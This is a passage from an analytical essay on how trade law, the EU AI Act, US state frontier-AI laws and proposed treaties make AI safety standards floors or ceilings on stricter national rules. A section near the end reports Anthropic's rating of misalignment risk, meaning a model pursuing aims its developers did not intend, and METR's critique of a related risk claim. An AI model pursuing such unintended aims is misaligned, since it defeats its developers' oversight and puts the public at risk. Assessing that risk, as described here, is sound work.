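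In deciding whether a country has kept to this, a panel must take account of international standards that the country applies. As in the tuna ruling, the standards must come from organisations open to bodies from all WTO members. A country that follows an international AI standard can therefore cite that standard in its defence. The article does not require a country to use the standard, or to justify rules that go further.

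A strict country could still be challenged under other GATS rules. In 2005 the Appellate Body held that the United States had broken its promise to open gambling services by banning online betting, because a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals or public order, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated domestic online betting on horse races the same way. A country that banned an AI service could face the same argument, with or without an international standard.

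### Security exceptions

Governments that restrict powerful AI often cite national security. The TBT Agreement recognizes this as a legitimate objective, but the rule must still restrict trade no more than necessary.

The main treaties on goods and services have stronger exceptions. They allow a government to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in circumstances concerning nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces, and war or another emergency in international relations. The TBT Agreement mentions security interests in its preamble but has no equivalent article, and lawyers disagree about whether the GATT exception applies to it.

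In 2019 a WTO panel rejected Russia's argument that a government alone decides when the security exception applies. The panel checked for itself whether there was an emergency and found one in Russia's relations with Ukraine. In 2022 panels rejected American security defences for tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency serious enough. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

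An AI rule for military suppliers would fit the listed circumstances fairly well. A permanent licensing system for commercial models would fit less well, because it guards against a possible future danger rather than a present emergency. A serious AI-assisted attack by another country might change that.

In practice, governments claim more freedom to set their own rules than the panels have given them. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, finds that national security has informally become close to an exception in WTO discussions of technology. When India argued that the TBT Agreement did not cover its telecommunications rules because their purpose was security, the United States correctly replied that the agreement lists security among its objectives. But a government that considers a measure vital to security has little interest in changing it when a trade committee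 objects.

### What WTO members have said about AI rules

As with food rules, most disagreements about technology rules stay in committee. By late 2025, members had raised 886 "specific trade concerns" on all subjects in the TBT committee, often about draft rules. Lachmann counts 47 by that summer about the digital side of products, such as software and cybersecurity. Members raised more than half of these after the start of 2020.

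A few large economies dominate these discussions. The United States raised or supported 25 of the 47 concerns, China 21, the EU 18 and Japan 17. China's measures were the target 19 times, the EU's 16 times and the United States' 3 times. Smaller developing countries hardly took part, although they would also have to adapt to the rules.

China raised a concern about the EU's AI Act in March 2022, initially making eight points. It thought the definition of an AI system was too broad and wanted the EU to drop regulators' power to see source code. The EU defended its definition by pointing to the OECD's, and said regulators would have to give reasons before they saw any code. China later questioned the testing procedures and the size of the penalties.

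Lachmann doubts that this exchange affected the law much. China stopped asking for a new definition, but the one the EU finally adopted was still broad, and in its replies the EU did more clarifying than negotiating. The EU also defended itself with a definition from the OECD, which would probably not count as an international standardising body under the tuna ruling. Governments can use texts from bodies with limited membership to persuade each other, even when those texts have no special status in trade law.

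The EU did not argue that its AI law was outside the TBT Agreement, which makes that argument harder to use later. But notifying a law does not settle whether the agreement covers it. China once said it had notified a rule on data only "to show good will" and that parts of the rule were outside the agreement's scope.

In November 2025 the committee held a session on standards for AI and other critical technologies, one of its eight thematic sessions that year, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. Disputes over digital rules also extend to services. In 2026 China objected in the WTO's services council to a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would cover "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors, as Third World Network reports. That law is not specific to AI, but a rule for assessing AI suppliers by country of origin would raise a similar complaint.

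*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines the AI Act's outright bans and finds that they could conflict with both agreements. Ko thinks the TBT rules on testing are flexible enough to leave some room for the Act, but still sees considerable scope for conflict and calls for reform of WTO law. These are predictions about how judges might rule, based on cases about asbestos, fish and railway equipment. Lachmann notes that the few WTO rulings on the digital economy all date from before the Appellate Body stopped working.

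### The case that trade law would cap AI rules

A challenger would have the strongest case against a national rule on what an AI product must do, in an area where ISO had already set a detailed standard. ISO is open enough to meet the test in the tuna ruling. The sardines ruling requires a close relationship between the standard and the national rule, so a country cannot comply by adopting only a few convenient parts of the standard. If the rule excluded a product that the standard accepted, the country would have to defend the rule's objective, the facts behind the rule and the means it chose.

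Even an uncertain legal claim could discourage a government from exceeding an international standard, as one allegedly did when Japan loosened its pesticide limits. Developers who disliked a stricter AI rule would tell legislators that copying the international standard was legally safer. A small country that wanted foreign AI companies to stay might decide that a lower failure rate was not worth a dispute.

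This case depends on how a panel would treat a country's chosen level of protection. If the panel accepted that level as given, a weaker standard would usually be ineffective by definition, and Article 2.4 would do little to limit how strict national rules could be. If the panel asked instead whether the standard provided reasonable protection, the country would be much closer to having to justify every increase in safety beyond the standard.

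### The case that it would not

A country could regulate much of what matters for AI safety without making a technical regulation. It could require developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let officials inspect their work. Article 2.4 would probably not apply to these duties, however strict they were. If a developer offered its model only as an online service, the GATS would allow the country to go beyond an international standard without explaining why, as long as the country met its other obligations.

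Where the TBT Agreement did apply, the exporting country would have to prove that the standard was good enough for the regulating country's purpose. That is difficult when experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is and the standard may be several years older than the models. But fast technical change could also help the exporter, since Article 2.3 forbids a country to keep a regulation if the reasons for it have disappeared or a less restrictive measure would now do.

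A ruling might also have no effect. The United States, home to many leading AI developers, has not joined the interim appeal arrangement, so an American complaint about European AI rules could end without a binding decision. If the United States threatened tariffs instead, the limit on European rules would come from American economic power, whatever the international standard required.

The argument is weakest for physical products that contain AI, such as cars, medical devices and robots. These are clearly goods, engineers have long written international standards for them, and their makers can show lost sales. A country that wanted a stricter rule for an AI system in a car would be wise to prepare its evidence in advance. It would face much less risk of a trade challenge if it required a chatbot company to publish its safety plans.

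If a few governments wrote an AI standard among themselves, exporters probably could not use it under Article 2.4 to challenge stricter national rules, but most countries would have had no say in it. Opening the standard-setting body to all WTO members would make the standard more widely acceptable but also give exporters a stronger legal argument against any country that later wanted to exceed it.

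## How AI laws and standards now treat stricter rules

Governments that belong to a larger union can face tighter limits on their AI rules than trade law imposes. EU member states generally may not add to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. American states still write their own AI laws because Congress has not overridden those laws, though the White House has tried to discourage them.

### What EU countries may add

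According to the AI Act's first recital, AI goods and services should move freely across the EU, so member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI unless the Act explicitly authorises it. EU lawyers call this maximum, or full, harmonisation. Besides its bans, the Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or control safety functions in medical devices. It imposes few or no duties on most other systems.

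*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the EU's AI Act occupies virtually the whole field of AI policy but imposes substantive obligations on only a fraction of AI systems, so it deregulates much more than it regulates. On this reading, member states cannot impose their own requirements on AI systems for which the EU has set none.

Italy tested this limit soon after the Act passed. Its government notified the European Commission of a draft AI bill, and the Commission replied with a critical opinion in November 2024. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, the Commission wanted Italy to drop restrictions on lawyers, doctors and other professionals who use AI systems that are not high-risk. It also objected to a compulsory "AI" label on generated content and to a duty to tell patients more about medical AI than the Act requires. Italy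 passed the law in September 2025 and still limited professionals to using AI in a supporting role. A Commission opinion cannot strike down a national law, so the Commission would have to sue Italy, or a company would have to persuade a court that EU law overrides the rule.

The Act leaves some room for stricter national rules. Police may use real-time facial recognition only where national law allows it, and under *Recital 37*, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, a member state may decline to allow it at all. Member states may also give workers more protection against their employers' use of AI. If a system proves dangerous despite complying with the Act, a national authority can order the developer to fix or withdraw it, subject to review by the Commission.

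The EU's founding treaties allow one more narrow exception. Under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a country can introduce a stricter rule after harmonisation only if it has new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and the rule addresses a problem specific to that country. The Commission then has six months to approve or reject the rule. This is a conditional ceiling with approval in advance, like the IMO's procedure for special sea areas. A government worried about powerful AI in general would probably fail the test, because its neighbours face the same danger.

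### How a technical standard gets legal force

Many of the EU AI Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must be "appropriately" accurate. The Commission therefore asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, which turn the legal requirements into technical ones. Commission officials attend the drafting meetings but do not write the text. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

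From then on, under *Article 40* of the Act, a system built to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. A developer may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. However, certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product instead of hiring an outside assessor, and if the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do so only if it applies harmonised standards, or an official substitute for them, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

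Suppose a harmonised standard accepts a credit-scoring system as long as it wrongly rejects women no more than 5 percentage points more often than men. A member state that prefers a limit of 2 points cannot write that limit into its law. Its regulator could try to prove that a system with a 4-point gap breaches the Act despite meeting the standard, but it would have to do so for each system separately. In practice, whoever chose the 5-point limit has set it for all 27 member states.

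It is hard to find out who makes such choices. A complainant who had asked about the drafters of the AI standards went to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's account of the complaint, the Commission had told the complainant in August 2025 that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet the Commission's own officials sit in the meetings. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

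### When a standard is weak or late

If the Commission thinks a finished standard is too weak, it can refuse to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the standard then carries no presumption of conformity. It may also write its own requirements, called common specifications, which carry that presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, it may do this only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard whose reference has been published or is likely to be published within a reasonable time.

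A developer that does not follow the common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. A member state that finds the specifications too weak can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission may amend them. Member states can object to a harmonised standard in a similar way, even after publication. If an objection succeeds, the required level of safety rises for everyone, but the country that objected may not raise it alone in the meantime.

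The bigger problem so far has been delay. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the policies and checks a developer uses to make sure its systems comply with the Act. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, were still in development a week later.

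The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the rules on high-risk systems, citing the missing standards as a reason. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, the common requirements are not in force, and member states have little freedom to write substitutes.

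The Commission could have argued that the missed deadlines justified common specifications, but the second condition requires it to conclude that no standard is likely to arrive within a reasonable time. That is hard to conclude while CEN and CENELEC are still working on the standards.

General-purpose models, which include the most powerful ones, have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. Member states cannot easily make up for a weak code, because the Commission alone supervises these models under the Act.

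### ISO/IEC 42001 and the case for separate European standards

The international counterpart to EN 18286 is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. Companies can hire an auditor to certify that they follow it, but certification does not give a developer the Act's presumption of conformity.

The Commission prefers to build on international standards, and CEN has an agreement with ISO that lets it adopt them whole. The Commission rejected that option here because it considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates this judgement to May 2024. A company using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives for AI and manages the risks to them, whereas the Act requires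 a developer to make sure that each high-risk system meets legal requirements meant to protect other people.

In EU law, ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore material that drafters of European standards may use, not a floor or a ceiling. Under Article 40, they must take account of international AI standards "that are consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests", so they can set aside any that are not.

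Companies that sell AI in many countries have good reasons to want Europe to defer to ISO. They could use one set of procedures and one audit everywhere, instead of paying for a second set that largely repeats the first. Small developers would gain most, for the same reason that small fruit growers gain from a common residue limit. Developers could also have started preparing much earlier if the EU had accepted ISO/IEC 42001, which was available 31 months before EN 18286 and before the AI Act became law.

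One argument for separate standards is their legal effect. Once a standard creates a presumption of compliance, anything the law requires but the standard omits becomes a gap in protection that regulators must close one system at a time. ISO's members also include standards bodies from countries whose governments disagree with Europe about surveillance or discrimination, and they did not write ISO/IEC 42001 to implement a European law. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, took part in drafting EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

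Europe gains little from writing separate standards for vocabulary or for measuring a model's error rate. It has more reason to decide for itself how many errors are acceptable and who must be protected from them. European drafters could adopt an ISO test and set a stricter pass mark, though the EU might then have to defend the difference at the WTO.

### Three American state laws

American states are in roughly the same position as EU countries were before the AI Act. Three states have passed similar laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and each law applies mainly to large developers.

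| Law | Takes effect | Notable requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

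A developer that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest version of each duty, much as a ship would if every coast on its route could set its own construction rules. But the duties mostly don't conflict. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California, and an audit done for Illinois would also be informative about the models used in Texas. Illinois may therefore raise standards nationally, as the United States did for tankers worldwide by requiring double hulls.

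SB 53 gives international standards only a small role. It requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its safety framework, but not to meet any particular one. The law also sets a ceiling for California's cities and counties by barring them from making their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers. The state legislature keeps its own freedom to exceed whatever Congress may require.

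### Federal floor or federal ceiling

Congress could set a national minimum and leave stricter state laws alone, or it could displace them, which American lawyers call pre-emption. Suppose a federal law required developers to report incidents within seven days. The effect on the two existing deadlines would depend on which kind of rule it was:

| Federal rule | New York (72 hours) | California (15 days) |
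|---|---|---|
| Floor | Keeps its deadline | Developers must report within 7 days |
| Ceiling | Can require no more than 7 days' speed | Keeps its deadline |
| Full harmonisation | 7 days | 7 days |

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

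The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so there would be little for a state to exceed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

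President Trump's executive order of December 2025 attempts to set a ceiling on state AI laws. William Fry's *The Executive Order That Proved Brussels Right* explains that agencies must consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state either not passing conflicting AI laws or agreeing not to enforce those it already has while the grant lasts. The order attaches similar conditions to some federal broadband funding.

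The order also instructs the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the federal ban on deceptive trade practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI outputs. The theory is that a developer who adjusts a model's answers to make them fairer is deceiving its users, so a state that requires the adjustment is requiring deception. William Fry calls this theory novel. Even if courts accepted it, it might not apply to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mainly require developers to publish, report and submit to audits. The order also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would bear more directly on those three states' laws, but it is doubtful whether an agency that regulates communications has the power to override state laws on AI developers.

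A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but the order can make strict rules expensive for states to keep. A state that depends heavily on federal grants may therefore give up a rule that a richer state would keep. Only Congress could impose a clear ceiling, and it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

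Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of rules would burden every developer, especially small ones. They also argue that because most models are available nationwide, one large state can in effect regulate the whole country, including people who have no vote there. They add that national security and competition with China are federal matters. William Fry takes the order as evidence that AI governance needs to be centralised, as it is in the EU.

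Those who want to keep state laws answer that Congress has not passed anything to replace them. The AI Act set common requirements for Europe, even if it stopped national governments from regulating more than it regulated itself. A moratorium on state laws would have set a ceiling without a floor. States can also test rules that Congress has not agreed on. If Illinois's audits turn out to be useless, other states can learn from that without having required audits themselves.

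The complaint that developers would face fifty different state rulebooks is weak against the three frontier laws, because large developers can comply with all three and the laws mostly don't apply to small ones. It is stronger against laws that would require incompatible changes to the same model, since no developer could comply with all of them. Congress could pre-empt those laws and leave the three frontier laws in place. A federal floor would also suit the gravest risks best, because a model that one state regulates loosely can still harm people in other states.

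### The Paris Call and the UN request

Governments have not yet agreed on any international AI requirement that a country could exceed. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

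The promises in the Paris Call are so loose that it is only guidance. The promise to share alerts comes closest to a common requirement, but it has no deadline, so a signatory could send its alert after three days or three months and nobody could show that it had broken the promise. The promise on testing is looser still, because each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He asked for negotiations and proposed no level of protection, so his call sets neither a floor nor a ceiling. Independent overseers would need a common requirement to check countries against, which suggests at least a minimum. Governments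 would still have to agree on that minimum and on whether countries with stricter rules had to justify them. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

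## How treaty wording could make an AI standard a floor or a ceiling

Anyone drafting the framework that Guterres asked for can borrow from several published designs. These designs devote much more space to countries whose AI rules are too weak than to countries that want rules stricter than the standard.

### What the proposals leave open

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would write safety standards for the most capable systems, help countries put them into national law and perhaps monitor compliance. Other countries might refuse to import AI from a country the organisation had not certified, or deny that country access to computing power. They see a need for monitoring where states are tempted to undercut each other, which is an argument for a floor. But they also want to reduce the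 friction that differing national rules cause across borders, and a strict rule can cause as much friction as a lax one. They do not discuss which aim should prevail when a country wants stricter rules than the international standard.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need rules that met an international minimum and the ability to enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods that incorporate AI, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. A country might have to adopt these bans to be certified, which would make excluding uncertified countries the default.

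In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say a country might fail certification because, for example, its rules are too lax or it does not enforce them. Neither example involves rules that are too strict. They also accept, in the full proposal, that blocs of countries may place additional requirements on "their firms". The standard would therefore be a floor for a country's own developers, but it is less clear whether a strict country could turn away a model from another certified country.

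Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and recommended their own treaty, which would cover civilian and military models trained with more than a set amount of computation. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would audit them. If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. Inspections and checks on chip sales would help catch cheating. Scholefield, Martin and Barten name no penalty for a government that fails to act, though they consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives to take part. They do not discuss whether a country could block a model the institutes had accepted.

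The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors come mostly from Chinese companies and research institutes, proposes a platform centred on the United Nations, with duties that vary according to a country's development and technical capacity. This could produce several floors instead of one. Public reviews would damage the reputation of a country that fell short, but the paper proposes no trade ban. It also has no rule for a country that wants to exceed the common standard.

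Strict countries could also write a second standard. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, suggests that the ten countries and the EU that first signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI could agree on safety thresholds that suit their shared attitude to risk. A separate track including the United States and China could set a safety baseline. A strict country would then share thresholds above the baseline with other countries, but it would still need to know whether it could apply them to models from outside the group.

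### One standard and two countries

Suppose governments agree that an outside tester must examine any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) before its developer releases it. Country A requires testing from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that threshold, and then makes the developer wait 90 days before release. Country B requires no testing.

Both figures have precedents. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, while President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required reporting above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements mostly favour lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

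Country C follows the standard exactly. A developer there has a small model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a large one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, and C requires a test only for the large one. If the developer offers both models in A, the treaty's clause about stricter rules determines what happens.

| Clause | A's testing from 10²⁵ | A's 90-day wait | B's lack of testing | Who must prove what |
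|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel-style | Survives | Survives | B must test above 10²⁶ | Reviewers must identify B's shortfall; A proves nothing |
| SPS-style | Survives with a risk assessment | Survives with a risk assessment of its own | Survives in practice | C makes the first case; A must then defend each rule |
| Role-based | Survives for A's developers and for models offered to A's users | Same | B must test its own developers' models above 10²⁶, but not imports | A must publish its rules and treat all countries alike |
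| Full harmonisation | Falls | Falls if the clause covers all conditions of release | B must test above 10²⁶ | C need only point to the difference |

A Basel-style clause would commit every country to the standard and let any of them adopt stricter rules. C's developer would have to submit both models for testing and wait 90 days before selling them in A. But C would have no duty to help A. If the developer let people in C download the small model freely, users in A could probably get a copy the same day.

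Under an SPS-style clause, A would need separate evidence for its two rules, because proof that small models can be dangerous does not show that a 90-day wait makes anyone safer. To justify the wait, A might show that software companies need about 90 days to repair the security flaws a new model can find. If they needed only 30 days, C could propose a 30-day wait that gave the same protection. B could continue to do no testing, because having no rules does not block other countries' exports.

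A role-based clause needs equivalents for the flag, port and coastal states of shipping law. The developer's home country could act as the flag state, and the country where people use the model could act as the port state. The nearest equivalent to a coastal state is a country that hosts a data centre serving users elsewhere. Country A could apply its rules to its own developers and to any model offered to its users. It could not apply them to Country C's developer just because that developer rents computers in Country A to serve customers in another country.

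The comparison with shipping also shows a weakness in this clause. Someone in B could use an untested model to attack A's hospitals over the internet, even if nobody had offered that model in A. Much like Spain when the Prestige sank, A could not protect itself by controlling its own market, so it would depend on the minimum that B's developers had to meet.

Full harmonisation would require B to start testing and A to give up its lower threshold. If the clause harmonised only testing, A could keep its 90-day wait. If it covered every condition of release, A would lose the wait too, and could use its evidence, however strong, only to argue for changing the standard.

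### A threshold that weakens with age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models that it once covered. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose the number of operations falls at that rate. After t years, the threshold that would still catch models as capable as those the negotiators had in mind is

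T = 10²⁶ × 10^(−t/2)

After two years, T is 10²⁵, the figure that A uses. After five years, which Fort gives as the typical interval between revisions of a standard, T is about 3 × 10²³. By then, a developer could match models at the original threshold with roughly 300 times less computation and avoid testing.

A's rule may therefore look strict when governments sign the treaty but only preserve the standard's original protection two years later. Under a Basel-style clause, A could keep lowering its threshold as training became more efficient. Under full harmonisation, A would have to wait for everyone else before lowering it. Under an SPS-style clause, A would have a good argument that it was seeking only the protection the negotiators intended, though it would still have to measure the efficiency gains.

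Faster revision would reduce the problem for every clause. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes change the threshold, and they report a suggestion that it might need revising every couple of months. Few governments would easily hand over that much power, particularly if the new threshold also limited how strict their own rules could be.

### Accepting other countries' tests

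A clause elsewhere in the treaty could take away country A's freedom to go further than the standard, for example by requiring it to accept other countries' test results. Scholefield and colleagues expect that safety institutes would have to recognise each other's results, because some tests need close access to a model's inner workings and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country. The World Internet Conference also wants major economies to take the lead in recognising each other's tests and certificates.

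If A had to accept C's test results but not its release decisions, A could judge the results against its own pass mark and keep its 90-day wait. C has no results for the small model, so A could still ask for a test. But if A had to accept C's decision that a model was fit for release, it would have to admit both models on C's terms. A's stricter rules would then bind only its own developers, and the treaty's standard would be a ceiling for imports even if the treaty called it a minimum.

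Several of these proposals draw on aviation, where international standards act as floors in some cases and ceilings in others. Trager and colleagues report that China recognises foreign flight-crew licences if the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum. Many countries still set extra safety requirements for foreign aircraft entering their airspace. For electrical goods, the IEC's certification system bars countries from repeating each other's tests, partly to stop them from making approval more burdensome.

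Trade law could have the same effect. Trager and colleagues argue that bans on imports from uncertified countries would probably satisfy WTO rules, partly because the bans would follow an international standard. If the new organisation were open enough for its standards to qualify as international standards under the TBT Agreement, C could cite the same standard to challenge A's additions.

### Evidence for a harm that has not happened

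A food regulator can often study a residue by feeding it to animals. But Country A wants to prevent catastrophes that no AI model has yet caused, so it has no past cases to count.

The absence of past cases does not prove that the models are safe. If each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 300 releases without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 uneventful releases would only just rule out a 1% risk at the usual 95% confidence level. This also assumes that each model is as dangerous as the last, but models are becoming more capable.

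The obvious alternative is to test what models can do, but the results are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

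A trial like that might well satisfy a panel, but it would be slow and cover only one kind of harm. C would also look for gaps between the evidence and the rule. If A's trial used a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, C could object that the trial proved nothing about models trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The EU lost the first hormones case partly because its cancer studies were too general in a similar way.

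Miotti and Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also review, argue that developers should have to provide positive evidence that their systems are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, they would have developers explain how a system reaches its conclusions, but they accept that this is not yet possible. The UK's safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

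When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. If A has the burden, the small model goes on sale there without a test. If developers bear the full burden, perhaps no advanced model goes on sale anywhere. Treaty drafters could seek a compromise by letting A ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks fall below a stated level. A could then justify its stricter rule by identifying serious gaps in that argument, without proving that the model was dangerous.

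### A disputed risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risk of catastrophe from its own systems. One part covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

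Outside reviewers may doubt ratings like these. In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think the report adequately supported it.

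In a dispute under an SPS-style clause, C would cite Anthropic's ratings and A would cite METR's criticism. A panel that followed the WTO's 2008 approach would ask whether A's own assessment was coherent and rested on respectable evidence, and METR's review would help A show that. The panel would not have to decide whether the ratings or the criticism was right.

The review alone would not justify A's lower threshold. A weak argument that models are safe does not prove that they are dangerous, and models trained with less computation are usually less capable. A would need to show that some of these models had become as capable as those trained with more.

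A government might not see the best evidence. For METR's review, Anthropic provided non-public material that a government with only the public report could not have examined. The EU had a similar problem with the hormone MGA. An AI treaty could let a panel draw conclusions against a country whose developers refused to hand over relevant material.

The evidence can also change during a dispute. METR (2026) later issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A trade panel may take a year or more, so it could easily rule on a document that has since been replaced.

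### Provisional rules

Drafters could copy the SPS rule on provisional measures, including its duties to seek more evidence and review the measure. This would help A considerably in the first year, because A could point to worrying test results from a few small models without having to complete a full risk assessment.

The review would be difficult if AI models changed faster than A could study them. WTO judges have described a shortage of evidence as temporary, which makes sense for a pesticide that stays the same while scientists study it. Suppose A's study takes 12 months and developers replace their models every six months. By the time A publishes its findings, the models it studied are two generations old. C can object that the findings no longer apply, and A can make the same objection to C's reassuring tests. A's rules might then remain provisional for as long as the technology kept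 changing, and they could be challenged again at every review.

A clause written for AI could let A renew its rules as long as it kept funding and publishing research. But a protectionist government would willingly fund some research to keep foreign models out. Alternatively, the clause could protect the rules for a fixed period, perhaps three years, after which a challenger would have to show that there was now enough evidence for a full assessment. That would give A time to act and still give C a way to end a rule that A had stopped trying to justify.

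Neither version would help if A could not examine the models. A small country with no major developers would depend on foreign companies for access, and those companies would have little reason to help it justify restrictions on their products. The duty to seek more evidence would be fairer if developers were also required to supply it.

### Who would judge

The safety institutes know more about advanced models than trade lawyers do, but they would not be neutral. If C's institute had approved the large model, it would be defending its own work when it judged A's additional requirements. Independent experts might have worked for a developer or helped write the standard. Such ties were one reason the panel's findings in the second hormones case were overturned.

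The World Internet Conference proposes binding dispute procedures for governments, companies, researchers and the public. Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, and they may drop a complaint to protect other interests. If C's developer could sue A directly, A would probably face more challenges. If the public could also sue, and the treaty contained a floor, someone could challenge B for testing nothing.

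Secret evidence would be a problem for any judge. A's intelligence agency might know that criminals were using a particular small model, but refuse to say how it knew. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency handled national intelligence about nuclear programmes through private briefings for its director general and a few staff. They suggest that an AI organisation could consider a standard that a state recommended without a technical explanation, though such a recommendation might persuade fewer people. Private briefings could protect A's sources, but C could not check whether A's reason was genuine.

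### Disguised protection

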